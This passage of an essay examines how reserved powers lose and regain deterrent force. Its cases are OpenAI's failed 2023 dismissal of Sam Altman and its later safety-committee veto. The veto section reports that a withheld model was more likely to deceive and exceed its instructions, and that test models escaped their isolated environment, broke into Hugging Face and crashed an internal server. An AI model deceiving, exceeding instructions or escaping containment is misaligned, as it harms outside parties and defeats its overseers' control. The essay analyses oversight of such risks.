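However, the 17% figure is shaky because, as Schmidt points out, each estimate relies on behaviour in a single round of the game. Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, then reran a six-round version and reduced the reward for defaulting. The theory implied that borrowers would behave as before and lenders would lend less. Neither happened, and no prior belief of this kind could account for the result.

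Lenders also occasionally lent again after a default, which the theory rules out. Schmidt suggests that they allowed for accidents. In his model, a coin toss sometimes replaces a player's intended move, and the other players can't tell when. Suppose this happens to 10% of moves and ordinary borrowers intend to repay half the time. A default then lowers a lender's belief that the borrower prefers repaying from 0.90 to 0.47, or from 0.33 to 0.05. A borrower with an excellent record may therefore still get loans after one default, while one with a middling record doesn't. When Schmidt fitted this and rival models to the data, the best-fitting allowance for error or prior belief varied between experimental designs, so a board can't use the model to predict how much forgiveness to expect.

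### Fighting off entrants in the laboratory

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game with one monopolist facing a different entrant in each of eight periods. Weak monopolists often fought the early entrants, even when the experimenters had created no strong monopolists for them to imitate. But several of Kreps and Wilson's more exact predictions failed. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) object that the design simplifies the players' choices so much that it reveals little about real markets. That objection matters less for reserved powers, because a board deciding whether to dismiss someone faces a simpler choice than a company setting prices.

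*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) provides the clearest evidence on what follows a concession. The study used the same payoffs with participants at Princeton University. A weak defender earned 300 if the entrant stayed out, 160 by conceding and 70 by fighting. Fighting therefore earned 90 less than conceding, while keeping out one later entrant earned 140 more than conceding to it. Entrants knew that one defender in three was strong and saw how their defender had answered every earlier challenge. Some groups played with four entrants and others with eight, and everyone played the sequence four times.

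Defenders who conceded faced more challenges, because most entrants who had seen a concession took it as a sign of weakness and entered. Compared with defenders who fought the first entrant, those who conceded earned more in that period but less in later ones. In a separate version with no later entrants, weak defenders chose to fight only 8% of the time, so most of the fighting in the longer game was probably meant to build a reputation.

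Defenders who conceded early tended to go on conceding, and nearly half of the weak defenders never tried to build a reputation. Several said afterwards, wrongly, that taking 160 every time earned the most money. The experiment therefore gives little information about how entrants would treat a defender who conceded once and then fought every later challenge. It also can't fully separate the effect of conceding from the character of the people who concede.

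One result is encouraging for holders who expect few challenges. Defenders facing four entrants fought the first one more often than defenders facing eight, by 24 percentage points, although theory predicts that they should fight less. People may therefore fight to build a reputation even where Kreps and Wilson's cut-off implies that they shouldn't, although facing four challenges in under an hour is very different from facing two in a generation.

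The borrowers and defenders in these experiments could always repay or fight if they chose to, so the results concern resolve. None of the experiments included an attempt to use power that failed because other people refused to cooperate.

### Do states pay for backing down?

The political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to the circumstances of that crisis, and so don't expect another retreat when circumstances change. He thought they attribute firmness to the adversary's character, so a state can become known to its adversaries as resolute but not as irresolute. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), studied how Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers in the Cold War judged their opponents during crises. He found that they reasoned from power and interests and did not cite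 earlier retreats. If Mercer and Press are right, a board that loses one confrontation has little to fear from its record, because challengers will look at the money, lawyers and allies it has now.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, tested the claim on 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, which range from threats of force to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it had used force and won. They also controlled for military strength, distance, alliances, democracy and the country's number of recent disputes.

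| Record of the target country | Compared with | Estimated difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded last year | No yielding in ten years | More than twice as likely |
| Yielded last year, counting only challenges from countries it had not yielded to | No yielding in ten years | About 60% more likely |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new disputes over territory | No yielding over territory in ten years | More than fifteen times as likely |
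| No victory by force in ten years | Victory by force last year | 50% more likely |

Onlookers therefore learn from a retreat, but less than the country that gained from it. The subject of the dispute matters even more. Yielding over something other than territory had a much smaller effect on later territorial disputes, and the estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. By analogy, a council that gives way over a budget may lose little of its deterrent value on safety, but it should expect further tests on safety if it backs down there. These are all relative risks, and even a doubled risk can be small because most pairs of countries have no dispute in most years.

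Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo mostly assumed how long the damage lasts. Their reputation measure starts at 1 in the year after a country yields and falls by 0.1 a year until it reaches zero ten years later. They tried other rates of decline as checks, but the ten-year figure is not a finding about how long challengers remember.

They argue that Press looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used an opponent's past conduct to judge its interests, so they discuss new information such as troop movements. A study of crises also leaves out the opponents whose reputations deterred a challenge. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not use force. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would find no direct sign of this reasoning.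 For the same reasons, a board's open disputes are a poor guide to whether its reputation matters. The Falklands also show that a mistaken reputation can encourage a challenge, since Britain did fight.

Selection also threatens the statistical result. Countries that get into many disputes have more chances both to yield and to face challenges, which could produce the correlation even if reputation had no effect. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo allowed for this, their main estimate fell from more than two and a half times to more than twice. A country that has yielded might also pick fights to restore its image, so they counted only disputes that the other side started. The effect remained when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between pairs but not unmeasured changes within them. For example, a government that loses public support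 for going to war may yield one year and be challenged the next, when the challenge would have come even if it had not yielded.

This doubt affects how the holder of a reserved power should respond to a failed first use. If the failure itself attracts challengers, one visible success might deter them, but if they are responding to the weakness that caused the failure, the holder has to repair that weakness.

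The two camps disagree less than they did. A sceptic who answered Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, agreed that a state's past behaviour probably influences its adversaries, but he rejected the inference that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. *What American Credibility Myth?*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's article in the same magazine, cites research showing that governments which make concessions to separatists face more separatist challenges. Separatist disputes are closer to a reserved power than most wars are, because one authority faces a series of challengers who want similar things.

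The evidence favours Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's view that past retreats matter, but it doesn't support the chain-store model's prediction that everyone challenges after a single concession. In their estimates, power and several other conditions mattered more than a recent retreat.

### Whether a new leader inherits the record

If reputation belongs to a person, replacing the directors after a failed use should restore much of the power's deterrent value. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found little sign of this among states. They compared countries where the leader who had backed down was still in office with countries where that leader had left, and found no statistically significant difference in the effect of backing down. This does not show that the effects are equal, and they call for more research.

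Lupton (2021), in *Reputation for Resolve*, focuses instead on individual leaders. Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 14-12*, describe two sets of survey experiments in the book. In the first, which tracked people's view of a leader over repeated encounters, firm statements improved that view, but weak conduct afterwards undid the gain. In the second, people judged a new leader largely by that leader's own conduct, whatever the predecessor's reputation. Lupton also studied the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who judged Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy differently although both led the United States. Scott Wolford's model of conflict in *The Turnover Trap* (2007) also treats resolve as a property of the individual leader.

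These findings conflict less than they first appear to. In Lupton's account, the state's earlier reputation affects how people see a new leader, most strongly at the start, when they know least about the person. The leader's early words and actions then strongly shape a reputation that is hard to change. A new board would thus inherit part of the reputation left by its predecessor's failure and have a short time to replace it with its own.

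A power can regain its deterrent effect even if new directors inherit part of their predecessors' bad record. In the earlier example of a holder that can lose even when strong, one failure lowered the probability that the holder was strong from 0.6 to 0.16, and challengers held back only if a use had more than a one-in-three chance of success. Suppose all the directors then leave and challengers rate their successors halfway between those figures, at 0.38. The expected chance of success is 0.38 × 0.9 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 0.47, so the power deters again. If the successors inherit the whole record, the chance stays at 0.31, which is too low to deter. The halfway point is invented, and neither study supplies a real figure.

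The reviewers doubt that Lupton can fully separate a leader's conduct from its setting, because the meaning of a statement depends on the balance of power. Jennifer Spindel, one of the reviewers, also asks whether a leader's reputation begins before they take office. It probably does for trustees and directors, who tend to have had long public careers. Appointing someone who has already resigned over a principle, or won a hard dispute elsewhere, may therefore deter more effectively than a firm statement from an unknown newcomer.

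### How far boards resemble states

A government that backs down usually keeps its territory, army and tax revenue, so it can stand firm next time if it chooses to. A company's board depends on people who can leave, and if the employees resign together, the board can be left with nothing to govern. Evidence from states is therefore much more informative about resolve than about failures in which staff or investors withdrew their cooperation.

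Many failed uses also resemble a lost war more than a retreat. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo excluded countries that fought and lost from their main measure because observers could read such a defeat in two ways. Egypt, for example, lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 militarily but gained politically, partly because attacking a stronger opponent showed resolve. When they did count losers as having a bad reputation, the effect was sometimes weaker. They also cite a study by Joseph Grieco in which states that had failed to use force faced more challenges from the same opponent, while states that had suffered defeat faced fewer. Unlike a board that never tried, a board that dismisses an executive and then has to reverse the decision has at least shown that it will act, though challengers may conclude that it can't win.

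Directors are also replaced differently from national leaders. A leader who gives way in a foreign crisis may stay in office for years, and the adversary rarely picks the successor. After a failed use of a reserved power, the old directors often leave, and the executives or investors who defeated them may help choose the new ones. Lupton's experiments suggest that newcomers can earn their own reputation, but challengers will ask whether these newcomers would ever use the power against the people who appointed them.

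## OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the directors of a nonprofit had the right to dismiss the head of a business worth tens of billions of dollars. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Five days later they reinstated him, and most of them left the board. Several of the people involved have since testified under oath, so outsiders know unusually well how this use of a reserved power failed.

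### What the board could do and what investors knew

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors. Donations didn't cover the cost of its research, so in 2019 the directors moved the business into a subsidiary that could take investment. Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the resulting structure in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The nonprofit's board fully controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft came to own 49% of the subsidiary and committed up to $13 billion, but had no seat on the board. Investors' profits were capped, and any excess went to the nonprofit.

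OpenAI warned every investor in writing that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", and that its duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. The mission was to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and for everyone's benefit. Investors who had read this could hardly claim that the board had misled them about its priorities. But the warning didn't oblige them to invest again or to stay neutral in a dispute.

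The law also favoured the board. Only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can generally sue to enforce the directors' duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Microsoft and the staff therefore had little prospect of reversing a dismissal in court.

The board had six members on the morning of 17 November: Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chair), Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist), and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. With Altman and Brockman opposed, a majority needed all four of the others.

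Sutskever explained how that majority formed in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible until several directors had left for other reasons. The outside directors then asked him for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

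### From the vote to the reversal

At noon on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was losing his job and his board seat. In public they said only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had a few minutes' notice, publicly promised that day to keep working with OpenAI under Murati. Brockman resigned, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki.

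By Saturday, Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, were pressing for Altman's return. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would not survive without him. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, said the directors' duty could not be to let the company die. One director, whom Sutskever identified as Toner, answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever also testified that the board discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and the other directors were more supportive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost immediately.

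On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who had been working for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. The directors wrote to staff that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to run a new AI research team.

On Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati was the first to sign, according to The Verge Today (2026). Sutskever also signed and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for changes to OpenAI's governance, according to Jones (2023). Shear, the board's own appointee, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to DeepLearning.AI's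 *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Shear's term ended on Tuesday. On Wednesday 22 November the board announced that Altman would return as chief executive and that D'Angelo would be the only director to stay, joined by two new directors.

### The pending share sale

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which they had few chances to sell. In November 2023 they were due to get one through a sale to Thrive, which press reports said would value the company at about $86 billion. After the dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of the purchase and considered marking the equity down to zero. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, compared with $29 billion a year earlier.

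The sale gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back, but it doesn't fully explain why they signed the letter, because an employee who didn't sign would have made just as much money if the revolt succeeded. Schelling's robber with six bullets relies on the same problem when he holds off a larger crowd, since each person would rather let others take the risk. Something else must therefore have made signing safe for the employees.

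### Microsoft's computers and its offer of jobs

Microsoft supplied the computing that OpenAI needed to train and run its models. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. But a cutoff would also have hurt Microsoft, whose own products relied on OpenAI's models and whose share price fell when news of the dismissal broke. Its first public statement promised continued support, so Microsoft's leverage over the board came mostly from what the board could foresee happening if the relationship deteriorated.

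The job offer was easier to believe because Microsoft stood to gain from honoring it. Courthouse News reported Nadella's testimony that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new AI company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. In Schelling's terms, the offer supported a warning, since many of the staff would have moved and Microsoft wanted them.

The job offer also made signing much safer. In the model of a staff revolt, offering everyone a job was enough to start a revolt even when it needed nine in ten employees. The order of events at OpenAI fits this result. Microsoft announced its new team on Sunday night, and the letter appeared on Monday. Its signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone.

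### How much of it was loyalty

Many employees were evidently attached to Altman. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). A reserved power is used only when someone has misjudged someone else. In this case, Sutskever, one of the four directors who used it, admitted under oath that he "had not expected" the staff "to feel strongly either way".

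The signatures of 91% of the staff don't show how much of the revolt was loyalty. Employees could have signed because they admired Altman, wanted to sell their shares or feared that their workplace would collapse. Sutskever's case points to fear of collapse. He had just voted to dismiss Altman, and he testified that he wasn't worried about his equity. He told the court that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. He is not a disinterested witness, since he still has a financial stake in OpenAI and believes it is probably paying his legal fees.

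If many employees feared that OpenAI would collapse, the revolt was partly self-reinforcing, because each announced departure made collapse more likely and gave the remaining staff another reason to demand Altman's return.

### The board's silence

The directors had 52 pages of evidence but published only one sentence of explanation. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from them. He suspected jealousies and called the episode "amateur city". The order could hardly meet Barnard's conditions for acceptance by staff when even the largest investor and the new chief executive didn't know the reasons for it.

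The board had a problem with its evidence as well as its public relations, because Murati had supplied most of that evidence but wasn't willing to defend the decision. Toner testified that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out and didn't realize that her own support would legitimize the decision.

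Sutskever hadn't checked Murati's accounts with the people they concerned. In his memo, he wrote that Altman had misrepresented Kwon's opinion about a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever never asked Kwon about it. When asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him, and he recalled no discussion with other directors about doing so. If the board had published the memo on Friday evening, it could have faced public denials by Saturday, with Murati, the memo's main source, unwilling to confirm her own account.

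The board's silence about what provoked the dismissal would have weakened deterrence even if Altman had not been reinstated. A future chief executive who doesn't know what the provocation was can't tell whether avoiding it would make dismissal less likely, and Myerson's measure of deterrent value depends on how much less likely it would be.

### The amoral-drift argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers the fullest argument that the revolt came from OpenAI's structure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way public companies lose their social commitments. For example, a bidder might offer a high price for a "clean" company, planning to make it more profitable by polluting. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, because one small holding won't decide the outcome and the shareholder therefore doesn't feel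 responsible for it. Directors who want to keep control expect such a bid and adopt the polluting strategy first.

Hart and Zingales's remedies take power away from shareholders, for example by giving it to a board that they can't replace. OpenAI had already gone further, but in the chapter's account it had guarded against the wrong people. It paid its employees partly in equity and gave Microsoft a share of its future profits, because a young company has little else to offer for scarce skills and computing. This turned its employees and Microsoft into "superstakeholders", who want profit as much as any shareholder does but can also cripple the company by leaving, whereas an ordinary shareholder who disagrees with a board can only sell.

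Equity also changes how much risk people want to take. Employees paid only a salary have reason to be cautious, because they gain little if a risk succeeds and may lose their jobs if it fails, while employees with shares get part of the upside. The chapter suggests paying staff more shares when the company meets safety goals, or raising money for salaries through debt that becomes expensive if the company abandons its mission. It also notes that safety is hard to measure, that a three-year share award won't restrain somebody whose work may prove dangerous in twenty years, and that few investors will lend on such terms.

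The argument explains the speed and size of the revolt well. But it can't show that profit was the main motive, for the same reason the letter can't. The chapter also describes its reconstruction of events as speculation.

### Poor execution, a hopeless power or a wrong decision

Sutskever blamed the process, which he said was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. Two of the new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale similarly found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable and had not told key stakeholders in advance, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond.

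The directors had reasons for some of these choices. Altman and Brockman sat on the board, and a leak would have let them organise before the vote. But the directors didn't need to stay silent afterward. They could also have interviewed witnesses who had left the company, secured a successor's public support, and given Microsoft their evidence an hour before the announcement. They probably still had a chance to make their case on Friday, when Microsoft was publicly backing Murati. By Sunday night, when Microsoft was offering her colleagues jobs, even a well-argued statement might not have been enough.

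Others think better preparation would not have saved the decision. Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies mustn't govern themselves, and the two new directors published a reply. The amoral-drift argument also supports this view, since even a board with a perfect case would have faced employees with shares to sell and a supplier, Microsoft, that could hire them all. But the same chapter suggests that the directors misread the staff and Microsoft because they were so far from the daily business. A better-informed board could have corrected that mistake. One failure under such poor conditions is weak evidence that the power could never have worked, though it suggests that the weeks before a share sale were an especially bad time to use it.

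The remaining possibility is that the staff were right and Altman should have kept his job. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. Fried and Reiter think worries about safety were at least part of the reason. The directors' accounts lie between these positions. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Daily Journal reported her testimony that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. McCauley said the board had "real doubts" that it could trust what Altman told it. A board that can't rely on its chief executive for information can't supervise safety, so the dispute about the motive may matter less than it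 seems. Altman denied the accusation in court and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

The lawsuit that produced this testimony didn't settle the question. Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. California Insider reported that he also accused Microsoft of helping to engineer the events of November 2023. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert witness, testified that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and misleading others about it. But he was assuming that Musk's lawyers had described the facts correctly, and Sutskever conceded that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review.

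On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. Because the case ended before jurors could weigh the merits, no court has decided whether Altman misled the board.

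The execution explanation has the best direct support, because a participant's account and an outside review describe the same main errors. It is also compatible with the other two, since a hasty board is more likely to make a wrong decision, and when a board has so little actual authority, fewer mistakes are enough to make it fail.

### Which kind of failure it was

This was not a failure of legality. WilmerHale accepted that the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned the decision.

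The dismissal failed only partly because the board lacked resolve. Sutskever changed sides within three days, but the three outside directors still had a majority of the four remaining votes. They held out for about two days after the staff letter, and at least one of them was prepared to say that the mission might justify losing the company. They eventually gave way, so nobody can rule out that more persistence would have worked. But a large part of the staff would have had to be bluffing about leaving, even though jobs were waiting for them at Microsoft.

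The board's lack of capacity explains more of the failure. It had to replace Altman and potentially 700 others, but it had neither a chief executive whom the staff would follow nor another source of computing power. The proposed merger with Anthropic might have supplied new leaders, but it fell through within days.

The board lacked that capacity in large part because others did not accept its judgement. It could not run the company without investors and employees, and they never heard a case for the dismissal that they could assess. A later chief executive would therefore be less secure than the scale of the board's defeat suggests. One with loyal, well-paid and employable staff can probably survive a vague accusation. The episode gives much less reason to expect the same outcome if the board documents a specific safety breach, particularly if senior employees are willing to confirm it in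 public.

### What the board obtained

The outgoing directors won some concessions. Altman returned as chief executive, but he and Brockman lost their board seats. D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, stayed on the board. The new board also commissioned the WilmerHale investigation, which kept Altman under formal review until March 2024, when he rejoined the board.

In exchange, the board lost most of the people who had been willing to use the power. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, a role it later gave up because of antitrust concerns. Fried and Reiter count the later departures of Sutskever and Murati, who both started competing companies, as a further loss for safety. It is uncertain whether the failed dismissal led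 to Sutskever's departure, since he testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company.

The day after Altman returned, the nonprofit's directors still had the formal authority to dismiss him by majority vote, and he had no vote on the board for nearly four more months.

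## OpenAI's safety veto since the failed dismissal

OpenAI's nonprofit has not tried to dismiss Altman again. Its directors have relied on a narrower power, a board committee's right to delay or stop a model's release. That committee's record is the best available evidence on whether an institution can rebuild a reserved power after a failed attempt to use one.

### The October 2025 structure

OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and, with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company into a different plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit, now called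 the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It controls the company through Class N shares, which let it appoint the directors.

The veto belongs to the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee and predates the current structure. When Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, joined the committee in 2024, Altman was a member and OpenAI described the committee's job as making recommendations. The nonprofit's board set out wider authority for the committee in a resolution of 15 September 2024. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October 2025 refers to that resolution and makes the committee's powers part of OpenAI's commitments to the state.

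| Subject | Operative words | Limit or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing company directors | The Foundation's board has "sole power and authority" to appoint them | "Sole" doesn't extend to removing them, and the Foundation may give up its Class N shares |
| Company directors' decisions on safety and security | They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" except the mission | OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security" |
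| Company actions on safety and security | The committee has "an effective approval right" | The right sits in a separate contract that OpenAI has not published |
| Releases | The committee may require measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" | The Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing this authority, but doesn't need consent |

The second term addresses an argument made inside OpenAI in 2023, when an executive told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. The charter now bars directors from using the need to save shareholders' money as a reason when they decide a safety question.

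The committee may also halt a model that satisfies all the company's own risk thresholds. Myerson prefers this kind of general standard to a list of triggers.

### What the attorneys general can and cannot do

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, in OpenAI's case "all of humanity". Jennings's office already had that role in November 2023. The agreements add better information and specific promises to enforce. Under the California agreement, senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a weakening of its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a step at the Foundation's expense. Disputes go to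 the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

This gives the committee an ally that the 2023 board lacked. If management released a model over the committee's objection, the attorney general could ask the court to enforce the agreement. A letter from 91% of the staff and an offer from Microsoft to hire all of OpenAI's employees, as in 2023, would not be a defence against the state's legal claim.

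But the state officials can't make employees stay or investors keep funding the company. The agreements don't let them halt a model themselves or force a reluctant committee to halt one. The 21 days are a notice period, although an attorney general who objected to a change could still sue under general charity law. The California agreement doesn't stop the full Foundation board from replacing the committee's members. Managers who wanted to escape a veto would therefore do better to try to influence the Foundation's directors than to defy the committee openly.

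California also wants OpenAI to stay. The agreement's preamble mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of economic impact a year, and OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in the state. A credible threat to move would put pressure on an elected attorney general. The parties can also renegotiate. Law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement should its structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

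### Two delays and a withheld model

Kolter, who now chairs the committee, testified about its record on 12 May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates critical of the restructuring, quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, the committee's requests for more data delayed a model. Kolter said there had been no pushback.

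So the committee does act, and management has gone along with it. But a weak committee would probably have got the same result, so this is limited evidence of strength. Kolter spoke of requests, and the public doesn't know which models they concerned, how long the delays lasted or what the reasons were. A short delay that management half expected would be an easy win. In the earlier invented example, two easy wins after a failure raise the probability that the holder is strong only from 0.16 to 0.21. The chance of prevailing in a hard case rises from 0.31 to 0.35, which is just enough to deter the challenger in that example but not a bolder one.

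The secrecy matters less for management than for everyone else. Altman presumably knows about the delays and can take them into account. Staff and investors, who would decide whether to resist a serious halt, have little information about the delays beyond one page of testimony.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done badly on alignment tests, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traced the decision to concerns that the company's researchers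 had raised.

Jackson calls the decision seemingly unilateral by the company, so it can't count as a use of the veto. The veto may still have influenced it, since a management that expects the committee to refuse a model has good reason to withdraw it first. But OpenAI had already paused some training that summer and was publicly calling for slower development, so it may have agreed with its researchers. The announcement fits both explanations. If the second is right, the episode didn't test the veto, because nobody was acting against the committee's wishes.

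The events of July 2026 are less encouraging. OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI needed a week to realise its own models were responsible. The committee's right to halt a release does not help when a model does damage before release. The committee also oversees development, so it could have intervened earlier if it had known enough. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed cyber tests three days later. OpenAI has put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation, but outsiders don't know whether anyone told it about these warnings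 at the time.

### Who sits on the committee and what they have to work with

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Everyone else who might vote to halt a model also helped run the company that would sell it. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second separate director. On 9 September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on AI safety, to its board and to the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation gives him only a non-voting observer's seat at the company. His appointment meets Delaware's condition of two separate directors. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair, which,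 read strictly, might mean someone already on the board in 2025.

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. Given these published views, management should expect him to vote for a halt in a serious case. But he has only one vote, and any members other than him and Kolter come from the directors who sit on both boards.

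The committee seems to have few resources. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The lack of staff would be easy to fix, because the California agreement requires the company to supply the staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides.

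The committee will still depend on employees for much of what it knows, as the 2023 board depended on Murati. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, warned the committee that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They are parties to the dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. If they are right about the fear, the committee will hear less about the next problem. Outside assessors may become a second source of information. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their findings will strengthen the veto if they reach the committee before a release.

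### Whether the directors are too free or too tame

Fried told Gioino that the present directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". Investors still cannot remove them. He doubts that they will do anything drastic soon, but thinks a structure has to work for decades, under future directors who are still unknown. Fried and Reiter therefore see a continuing risk that directors will harm investors and their own mission at the same time.

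Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen had the opposite worry. Just after the restructuring, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Gioino's report that Altman selected the current board is too sweeping for the board that followed the dismissal, since D'Angelo stayed on after voting to remove Altman. Later appointments give Weissman's worry more support. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain.

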